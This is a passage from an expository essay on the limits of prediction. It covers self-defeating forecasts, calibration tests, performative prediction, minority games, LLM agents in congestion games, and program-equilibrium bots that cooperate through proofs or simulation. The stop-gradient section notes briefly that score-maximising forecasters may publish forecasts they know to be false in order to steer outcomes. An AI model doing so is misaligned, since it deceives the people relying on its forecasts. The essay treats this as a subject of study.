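Many learners get their data from other learners, as traders and poker players do. Practical learners produce sequences that are quick to compute, and Legg found a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps. But this predictor runs all programs of up to n digits for twice that long, so it needs far more time than the programs it predicts. A learner doesn't have that much more time than its equals. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. An opponent made from a copy of the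 learner and one instruction to reverse its prediction is barely longer or slower than the learner, but the learner never predicts it correctly.

Two learners that react to each other can also produce a sequence more complex than either learner. In repeated matching pennies, a program that generates one player's moves generally has to contain both players. Two 500-digit learners can therefore produce a sequence with a complexity of up to about 1,000, and no 500-digit learner can learn to predict all such sequences. But the sequence can also be easy to predict. If both players instead win when the pennies match, they may settle on heads within a few rounds.

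As in matching pennies, a predictor that guesses by tossing a fair coin will be right half the time on average, whatever digits its opponent chooses. No computable predictor can guarantee a better average, because an opponent can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the digit it is less likely to guess.

### Rain whenever the forecast is below one half

A forecaster who gives probabilities might aim only for calibration, a match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that a forecaster cannot guarantee even this. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, credits Oakes with the first examples.

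In their example, rain follows the same rule as the jams on the mountain road and falls on exactly those days when its forecast chance is below 50 per cent. Every forecast is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The jams depend on drivers hearing the bulletin, but a deterministic forecaster can fail in this way even if its forecasts are kept secret, because an opponent can calculate them from the past weather.

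### Randomising between neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated on every sequence. Such a forecaster might toss a coin to decide whether to announce 40 or 50 per cent.

Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any probabilities it used, the forecaster could announce the correct probability each day, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast, and would be almost calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can use mixed (randomized) strategies does no worse by committing to one first. So the forecaster must have a single mixed strategy that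 is almost calibrated whatever Nature does.

That proof does not specify the strategy, but Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give one simple enough to carry out by hand. The forecaster chooses from forecasts of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and records how often it has rained after each. If it has rained after some forecast exactly as often as that forecast predicted, the forecaster announces it again. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair always exists, because it cannot rain too seldom after forecasts of 0 or too often after forecasts of 100.

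Suppose it has rained on 46 per cent of the days with a 40 per cent forecast and on 48 per cent of the days with a 50 per cent forecast. The errors are +0.06 and −0.02. To make them cancel on average, the forecaster announces 40 per cent with probability ¼ and 50 per cent with probability ¾.

Let a be 1 if it rains today and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the past error of a forecast c by a − c gives a positive number if today's weather adds to that error and a negative number if it reduces it. The expected value is

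¼ × 0.06 × (a − 0.4) − ¾ × 0.02 × (a − 0.5) = 0.015 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.0015.

The weather, a, cancels out, so on average Nature cannot worsen the record by choosing rain or sunshine. The small remainder comes from the distance between the two forecasts. The long-run expected calibration error is at most half that distance, or 5 percentage points here, and a finer grid lowers this bound.

The calculation assumes that a is the same whichever forecast the forecaster draws. Nature may know the procedure, the history and the probabilities ¼ and ¾, but it must not see today's draw before choosing today's weather. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) likewise describes the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. If Nature sees the draw, it can send rain after a forecast of 40 per cent and sunshine after a forecast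 of 50, as in Oakes and Dawid's example. Randomising therefore doesn't help with a bulletin that drivers hear before they set out, because they can react to the draw.

Foster and Hart propose judging public forecasts less strictly. Ordinary calibration keeps separate records for forecasts of 49.9 and 50 per cent. *Continuous calibration* pools nearby forecasts, and a deterministic forecaster can achieve it even if everyone hears the forecast first. On the mountain road, the bulletin could alternate between 49.9 and 50 per cent. The road would jam after every 49.9 and stay clear after every 50, so a jam would follow half of the forecasts near 50 per cent. The pooled record would look well calibrated, though a driver who knew the rule could predict jams much better than the bulletin.

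### Passing a test without knowing anything

The hand procedure only balances new errors against old ones, without barometer readings or observations of the sky, and Foster and Hart suggest calling it "backcasting" rather than forecasting. Foster and Vohra's survey uses a sequence of alternating dry and rainy days to show how little calibration requires. The last column adds the Brier score, for which lower is better.

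| Forecasts for dry and rainy days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 0%, 100% | yes | 0 |
| 10%, 90% | no | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the last row is far more useful than the one in the first but fails the test. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which also rewards forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. The score is good for comparing forecasters but can't show whether a single forecaster knows the true probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair can score no better than 0.25 on its tosses, and someone who says 50 per cent out of ignorance gets the same score.

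A cleverer test would not solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers tests that accept or reject a forecaster based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and that rarely reject someone who announces the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows the test, but nothing about how the outcomes are generated, can pass with the same high probability on every possible sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew how the outcomes were generated could announce the true probabilities and pass, so some randomized strategy passes without that knowledge. Shmaya extended the result to a very broad class of tests, including some that need an infinite record to reach a verdict.

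An ignorant forecaster may need an unrealistic amount of computing power to pass some tests. Foster and Vohra describe a test, devised by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors and rejects anyone who did not expect the correct factors. The test is quick to run, but passing it without knowledge would require factoring large numbers, for which no efficient method on ordinary computers is known. A test can also compare two forecasters and identify which one knows the true probabilities, if one of them does, because the ignorant one does not know what the other will say.

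### A market that prices its own prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends calibrated forecasting to mathematics. The paper's algorithm assigns probabilities to statements such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. It sets these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

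The sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true exactly when the algorithm gives it a probability below one half, so the sentences for successive days form Oakes and Dawid's sequence for this algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 50 cents. Otherwise traders could profit by buying true sentences if the price stayed noticeably lower, or by selling false ones if it stayed noticeably higher.

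This works because the traders must adjust their orders continuously as the price changes. None can buy heavily at 49.99 cents and sell heavily at 50, so there is a price in between at which they have nothing to gain. As with continuous calibration, the algorithm succeeds by a standard that ignores very small differences in the forecast. The algorithm still cannot determine whether the sentence is true on a given day, although anyone who later computes that day's price exactly can.

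The algorithm is computable but takes a great deal of computation. On day n it combines the first n trading strategies on an endless list, each with many different spending limits, and then searches for prices at which the combination makes almost no money. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the strategies and prices. They call the method "ultimately impractical".

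They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how many days its price will take to come within a chosen distance of $1. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given statement was provable, which no program can do for every statement. We would search for a proof while watching for a price that was still too low after its deadline, and one of the two would always turn up.

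## Public forecasts that change the outcome

A pollster who publishes one forecast of one election needs a number that is still correct after the voters have read it, whereas a long series of forecasts can pass a calibration test even if every one is wrong. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. But two papers from 1954 proved that at least one possible public forecast comes true if the outcome responds continuously to what the forecaster publishes. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considered a commodity market, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered polls.

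### A forecast that comes true

Suppose that a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were an even split, and that some voters like to back a winner. If the pollster publishes the share p, the candidate receives

R(p) = 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

A forecast of 0.52 is slightly wrong, because it raises the share to 0.524. A forecast of 0.525 gives a share of 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.525, so it comes true.

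Now suppose that the candidate's supporters stay at home when they think the race is won. The candidate receives 0.48 of the vote if the forecast is above 0.5, and 0.52 otherwise. No forecast comes true, as in the mountain road example.

The 1954 proofs use L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. For a single vote share, the proof is short. The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because vote shares lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero somewhere in that range. With the complacent supporters, the difference jumps from +0.02 to −0.02 at one half and is never zero. Forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties, require the full theorem.

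Electorates consist of whole voters, so their response to a forecast is never perfectly continuous. This matters little if voters change their minds at different forecasts. In an electorate of 10,000 where no two voters switch at exactly the same forecast, some forecast is correct to within one vote. With the complacent supporters, no forecast is even approximately correct, because they all react at the same point.

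### What the theorem leaves open

A response can have several fixed points. Suppose that each extra point in the forecast adds two points to the candidate's share, but that loyal voters keep the share between 0.44 and 0.56. Forecasts of 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56 would all come true. A pollster who cares only about accuracy can forecast either 0.44 or 0.56 and be right, and so in effect chooses the winner.

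*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In Palacio-Vera's model, if trackers fully believe a forecaster, the forecaster can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, because the announcement gives the trackers a common expectation.

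The theorem also doesn't help forecasters find the right forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, which any forecaster faces. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster must also know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. For example, if only half the impressionable voters trust the pollster, the coefficient falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the correct forecast is 0.522 instead of 0.525.

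Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the 1954 analysis to a whole economy under uncertainty, where a forecast has to reflect changing data. Jordan found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Performative prediction

A forecaster who doesn't know how a forecast will affect the outcome can publish one, observe what happens and try again. Companies do this when they retrain a predictive model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the modern theory of such feedback. It calls predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

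Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty, on a case z, its *performative risk* is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model thus affects this average both by making the predictions and by changing the data. Each round of retraining ignores how the new model will change the data, and chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the data produced by the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

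Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the loss is the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the outcome moves less than the forecast. The table shows the results for a pollster who starts at 0.5 and then publishes each result as the next forecast.

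| Response to the forecast p | Successive forecasts | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5) | 0.5, 0.52, 0.524, 0.5248, … | 0.525 |
| 0.52 − 1.5(p − 0.5) | 0.5, 0.52, 0.49, 0.535, 0.4675, … | 0.508 |
| 0.48 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0.52 | 0.5, 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48, … | none |

The middle row has a fixed point, but each new forecast is further from it than the last. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold.

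*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a convergence result that does not require the condition on ε. If the data contain a stable signal, roughly a pattern that the model does not create, retraining with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) converges to the direction of that signal, however strong the model's influence. The direction fixes the relative weights the model gives to its inputs, but not their size.

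### Stable forecasts and good forecasts

A stable forecast does not always have the smallest expected error. If the first row of the table is read as a candidate's chance of winning instead of a vote share, the stable forecast is still 52.5 per cent. But the expected squared error is lowest at a forecast of 53.3 per cent, which raises the candidate's chance to only 52.7 per cent. Overstating the chance adds a little to the expected error, but reduces it by slightly more by making the result less uncertain. A reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes these two effects and suggests that they could explain human overconfidence, since confidence often helps people succeed.

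Forecasters who maximise their score may therefore publish forecasts they know to be false. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study training methods that avoid this. A "stop-gradient" makes the training procedure treat the outcome as independent of the forecast, so the forecaster is not rewarded for influencing it.

In the election example, the gap between the stable forecast and the best one is less than a percentage point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap is always small if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is sufficiently curved. Without such conditions, a stable forecast can be the worst one possible. For example, if a pupil's chance of passing an exam always equals the chance the teacher announces, every announcement is correct. But announcing 50 per cent leaves the result as uncertain as a coin toss, while announcing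 100 per cent guarantees a pass.

Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasters can efficiently learn randomised forecasts that pass a broad range of calibration tests, even if the response to a forecast is unknown and has jumps. In the example of the complacent supporters, a pollster could toss a coin at each election to choose between forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501. The pollster would pass a test that pools forecasts this close together, as Foster and Hart's continuous calibration does. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass every such test and still have the largest possible error, as the teacher's forecast of 50 per cent does.

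Learning from the results can also mislead a forecaster who sees only some of the people affected. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its existing users to make predictions about everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning about it.

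### Several forecasters at once

Travel times depend on the recommendations of several navigation apps, and each app learns from traffic that the others have helped to create. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium among such forecasters. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no forecaster could do better on the data that the current models produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no forecaster could do better by changing its model, taking into account how that change would affect the data. They show that repeated retraining finds a performatively stable equilibrium under mild assumptions, whereas efficient methods for finding a Nash equilibrium need a stronger condition called monotonicity.

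*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another route to stability. If each forecaster uses a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then a random mixture of the models they used over time is stable. Stability again means only that no forecaster would want to change models given the current data, so all the apps could settle on a poor pattern of traffic.

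### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist Brian Arthur describes a crowd whose attendance at a bar depends on its own forecasts. Each of 100 people wants to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, on Thursday if fewer than 60 will be there, and otherwise prefers to stay at home. All 100 go if they all believe a forecast below 60, and nobody goes if they all believe a forecast of 60 or more. As with the complacent supporters, the response jumps, so no shared forecast can be right.

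Arthur's simulation gave each person several forecasting rules, drawn at random from a pool of several dozen. One rule, for example, repeated last week's attendance, and another averaged the last four weeks. Each person acted on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate lately. Attendance never settled over the 100 simulated weeks, but it averaged close to 60. On average, about 60 per cent of the rules in use forecast fewer than 60 people and about 40 per cent forecast more, although individuals kept switching rules.

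Attendance came close to the bar's capacity because people disagreed. Differences in how much crowding people tolerate also prevent a sudden drop in attendance at a single forecast value. If some people tolerate 40 others and some tolerate 80, attendance falls gradually as the public forecast rises, and a correct forecast may exist.

People in laboratory experiments often achieve something similar. When players decide whether to enter a market with limited room, total entry comes close to capacity even though individual choices remain hard to predict, according to *The Coordination Gap* (2026).

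### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified El Farol into the minority game in 1997. In each round, an odd number of players, N, each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The players see which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories.

In the standard version, each player starts with two randomly chosen strategies. A strategy is a table that lists which side to choose after every possible history. The player follows whichever of the two would have won more often so far.

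If one side counts as +1 and the other as −1, the sum of all the choices measures how lopsided a round is. The variance of this sum divided by the number of players, σ²/N, is the game's volatility. If every player tosses a fair coin, the volatility is 1. A lower volatility means more players win in a typical round.

Robert Savit, Radu Manuca and Rick Riolo found in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, and Phase Transitions* (1999) that the volatility depends mainly on the ratio 2ᵐ/N and is lowest near 0.34, where the game undergoes a phase transition. For N = 101 players, this gives 2ᵐ ≈ 34, or a memory of m ≈ 5.1 rounds. The nearest whole number of rounds is 5, which gives a ratio of 32/101 ≈ 0.32. A memory of 6 gives about 0.63.

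Below the transition, there are few possible histories and therefore few really different strategies. Many players use the same ones and make the same choices, so the volatility can be far above 1. But the last m results don't help anyone predict the next winner, because the players' reactions have removed any pattern, much as trading removes profits that everyone knows about. Above the transition, there are too few players to remove every pattern, so the history still contains some information about the next winner. As the memory grows further, the volatility rises back towards its level when players choose by coin toss.

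### Language-model agents in the same games

Copies of one language model are likely to react the same way to the same information. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies do well in games where they should make the same choice and badly in games where they should make different ones. Knowing that they are copies can make them do even worse in the second kind of game.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested how a shared forecast affects such a crowd. Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road used by n agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. Adding one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would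 probably switch to that road and might congest it, raised the average to 95 minutes.

About 96 per cent of the agents now crowded onto one road. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes but could have cut this to 26 by being the only one to switch. Almost none did, because they expected the others to switch. The forecast was wrong every day because the agents believed it. Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds, and all ten populations were still stuck in this pattern.

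People were much less uniform than the agents. Six groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Only 11 of these 120 people took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

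The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini lowered its average time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even with the tip alone. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

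In groups of 20 agents that otherwise saw only the previous day's travel times, warning five agents reduced the average travel time from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. When only five were warned, they avoided the road that the others favoured, so the two groups' reactions partly cancelled out.

Language models have also done poorly at El Farol. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 small games. With four agents and room for two, larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Four players tossing coins would overcrowd it in 31.25 per cent. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and in how the agents randomised.

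Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that the effect of agents' sophistication depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven very small language models forecast demand from recent figures, and each agent tended to follow or oppose its own model's forecast. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, agents that chose at random overloaded it least. When it had room for more than about 60 per cent, diverse agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it.

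A better model might still help its owner while few others have it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in an 11-player minority game with a three-round memory. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent won or lost one point per round, and Chong and colleagues analysed the last 50 of 100 rounds.

| Agents running the stronger model | Their average score minus the others' | Volatility (coin tosses = 1) |
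|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | no others | 2.59 |

Chong and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Suppose that the weaker agents choose a predictable side with probability ½ + e, and that each stronger agent takes the opposite side with probability q. In a large population, the stronger agents outweigh the crowd they are exploiting once their share exceeds

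2e / (2e + 2q − 1).

The estimates e = 0.039 and q = 0.737 put this threshold at about 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The measured advantage disappeared at 0.13. With only two or three runs for each mixed group, the lone agent's advantage could be chance. The loss with six agents is clearer, but it does not show that the stronger model predicted the other agents' choices, because any six agents that share a rule tend to form a majority, and the majority loses.

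In theory, randomising should help if the stronger agents randomise more as their share grows. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number, but most choices did not follow it. The stronger agents' choices became less alike in two of three group sizes, but their advantage did not return.

A similar change did help in Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents sent jobs to two servers, one of which had recovered from a failure but was still reported as down. In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round, when the recovered server could take six and the other two. Every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent that saw proof of the recovery chose the recovered server, so the group completed six jobs when eight were possible. The researchers then gave agents numbers without saying how to use them.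 In groups running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread out more and completed more jobs than agents who all had the same number, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

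## Agents that simulate each other

The agents that chose between two roads could only guess how the others would react, but a program that has its opponent's code can run that code. Suppose program A decides by running program B against A, and B decides by running A against B. A then starts a copy of B, which starts a copy of A, and so on. No copy can finish before the one it started, so neither program ever reaches a decision. Wolpert's self-simulating computer avoids this regress because its output only has to include an unfinished simulation, whereas A needs B's final answer.

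### Matching pennies between two programs

A program can avoid the regress by analysing its opponent's code without running it, but in some games this can't make both predictions succeed. Suppose two deterministic programs read each other's code and play matching pennies. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let e be Even's choice and o Odd's. If both programs predict each other exactly and play a best response, Even matches Odd and Odd does the opposite of Even:

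e = o and o = 1 − e.

Together these give e = 1 − e, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. So at least one program must run forever, predict wrongly or play something other than its best response. The proof doesn't depend on how the programs make their predictions or how fast they run.

One program can still predict the other. If Even's program is deterministic and gives an answer against every opponent, a program for Odd can run it and play the opposite, just as the program D reversed its predictor's forecast. Likewise, a program for Even can beat any such program for Odd by running it and matching its move.

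Economists began to study players of this kind in the 1980s. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, pointed out that theorists had at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games with several stages. In the second part, Binmore (1988) modelled rational players as computing machines. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote Binmore's suggestion that players could begin a game by exchanging Gödel numbers, which encode their programs. Binmore also thought that a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly.

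Luca Anderlini in 1990 and David Canning in 1992 proved that no program of this kind is best in general. Canning's paper, *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a program can act rationally if it considers only rational opponents and certain solvable games, and that the result is then a Nash equilibrium. Programs can also be rational for many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own program.

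Prasad (2009) showed in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* that no program can compute a Nash equilibrium for every finite game whose payoffs are computable numbers. This limit applies even if no agent reads another's code. It arises because approximating two such payoffs ever more closely may never determine whether they are equal.

These obstacles depend on the game. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for everyone. If the players can talk beforehand, and both their strategies and their occasional mistakes are computable, that outcome is the only equilibrium outcome.

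### Two solutions instead of none

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two programs that each respond optimally to the action they predict from the other will therefore both defect. They can easily predict each other, but both would do better if both cooperated.

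Programs that read each other's code can each cooperate on the condition that the other does. Suppose each program does whatever it predicts the other will do. If the predictions are correct, their actions a and b satisfy a = b and b = a. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions. Matching pennies has no solution, because one player tries to match the other's action while the other tries to differ. To cooperate, the programs only need a way to reach the cooperative solution without running each other forever.

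The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to compare it with its own. CliqueBot cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 points each, and a player who submits a different program against CliqueBot earns at most 0. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program. He also proved that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs the players could reach by choosing strategies independently, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to.

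This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code is enough to make the programs defect.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the axioms it uses are true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

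Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so P is true. The programs' proof system can itself prove this implication, so it can also prove P by Löb's theorem.

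To see why, let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P is true."

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P.
2. If P is provable, the FairBots make it true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. Step 2 is exactly what L states, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

FairBots don't need identical code to cooperate, and can even be written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

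The outcome depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Suppose that a program called CupodBot searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it doesn't find one. By the same argument, two CupodBots each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than FairBot.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when FairBot meets CupodBot and both search only for proofs up to the same length, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the two programs turns each into the other. Because the proof system treats the two actions alike, the programs must act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Each program therefore fails to find a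 proof of a true statement about the other's action. Mutual prediction can thus fail in the prisoner's dilemma too, whatever the limit on proof length.

Two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough, by a version of Löb's theorem that Andrew Critch proved for bounded proofs. But a program with a limited search can't always predict an opponent whose action depends on the failure of a search with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, AntiBot, that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself, and cooperates only if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make the proved statement false, so there is none. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this.

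### Cooperation by simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is easier, if the regress of mutual simulation can be stopped. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action.

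If two such programs meet, each run in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating immediately and ending the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chance that the chain contains exactly n runs, counting the original program, is 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05. The expected number of runs is

1/ε = 1/0.05 = 20.

The chain goes beyond 100 runs only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the chance that it never stops is zero, because 0.95ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the original. Both players therefore always cooperate.

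A player can't gain by submitting a different program. If the new program cooperates with probability c, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c. The new program's expected payoff, using the table above, is

3(0.05 + 0.95c) − c = 0.15 + 1.85c.

This is highest when c = 1, which gives the 2 points that both players already had. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

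The same method stops the regress in matching pennies but doesn't produce successful predictions. Suppose each program plays heads outright 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other, and Even copies the simulated move while Odd reverses it. If e and o are now their probabilities of playing heads, then

e = 0.05 + 0.95o and o = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − e).

The solution is e ≈ 0.526 and o ≈ 0.501, so Even wins almost exactly half the time. Each program runs a correct copy of its opponent, but the copy and the real opponent use different random numbers.

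### One level deeper

Another way to stop the regress is to limit how many steps ahead each player reasons. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses without considering the others, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) applies this to a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2, and level k picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

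A level-2 player predicts level-1 players exactly. But two players at levels a and b can't each be one level deeper than the other, because a = b + 1 and b = a + 1 would give 0 = 2. Lewis and Richardson's predictor and subject have the same problem, because each would need to take more steps of calculation than the other.

Reasoning at a higher level doesn't always help a player win. In a large group of level-1 players, the winning number is about 22.2, which a level-2 player picks. A level-5 player picks 6.6 and loses. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses this fact to test language models, counting an answer as correct only if it is exactly one level above the opponent's.

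A player can also estimate the opponent's level from earlier moves, as in the models of rock-paper-scissors in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). But these players consider only opponents less sophisticated than themselves, so two players at the same level underestimate each other.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Oesterheld's program runs into trouble with three players. If each program simulates both of its opponents with probability 0.95, one run starts 1.9 others on average, so the simulations tend to multiply. Let f be the probability that they all eventually stop. A run stops either by acting outright or by starting two simulations that both stop, so

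f = 0.05 + 0.95f².

The solutions are 1 and 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. Cooper and colleagues show that the smaller one applies, so the programs have about a 5 per cent chance of ever finishing.

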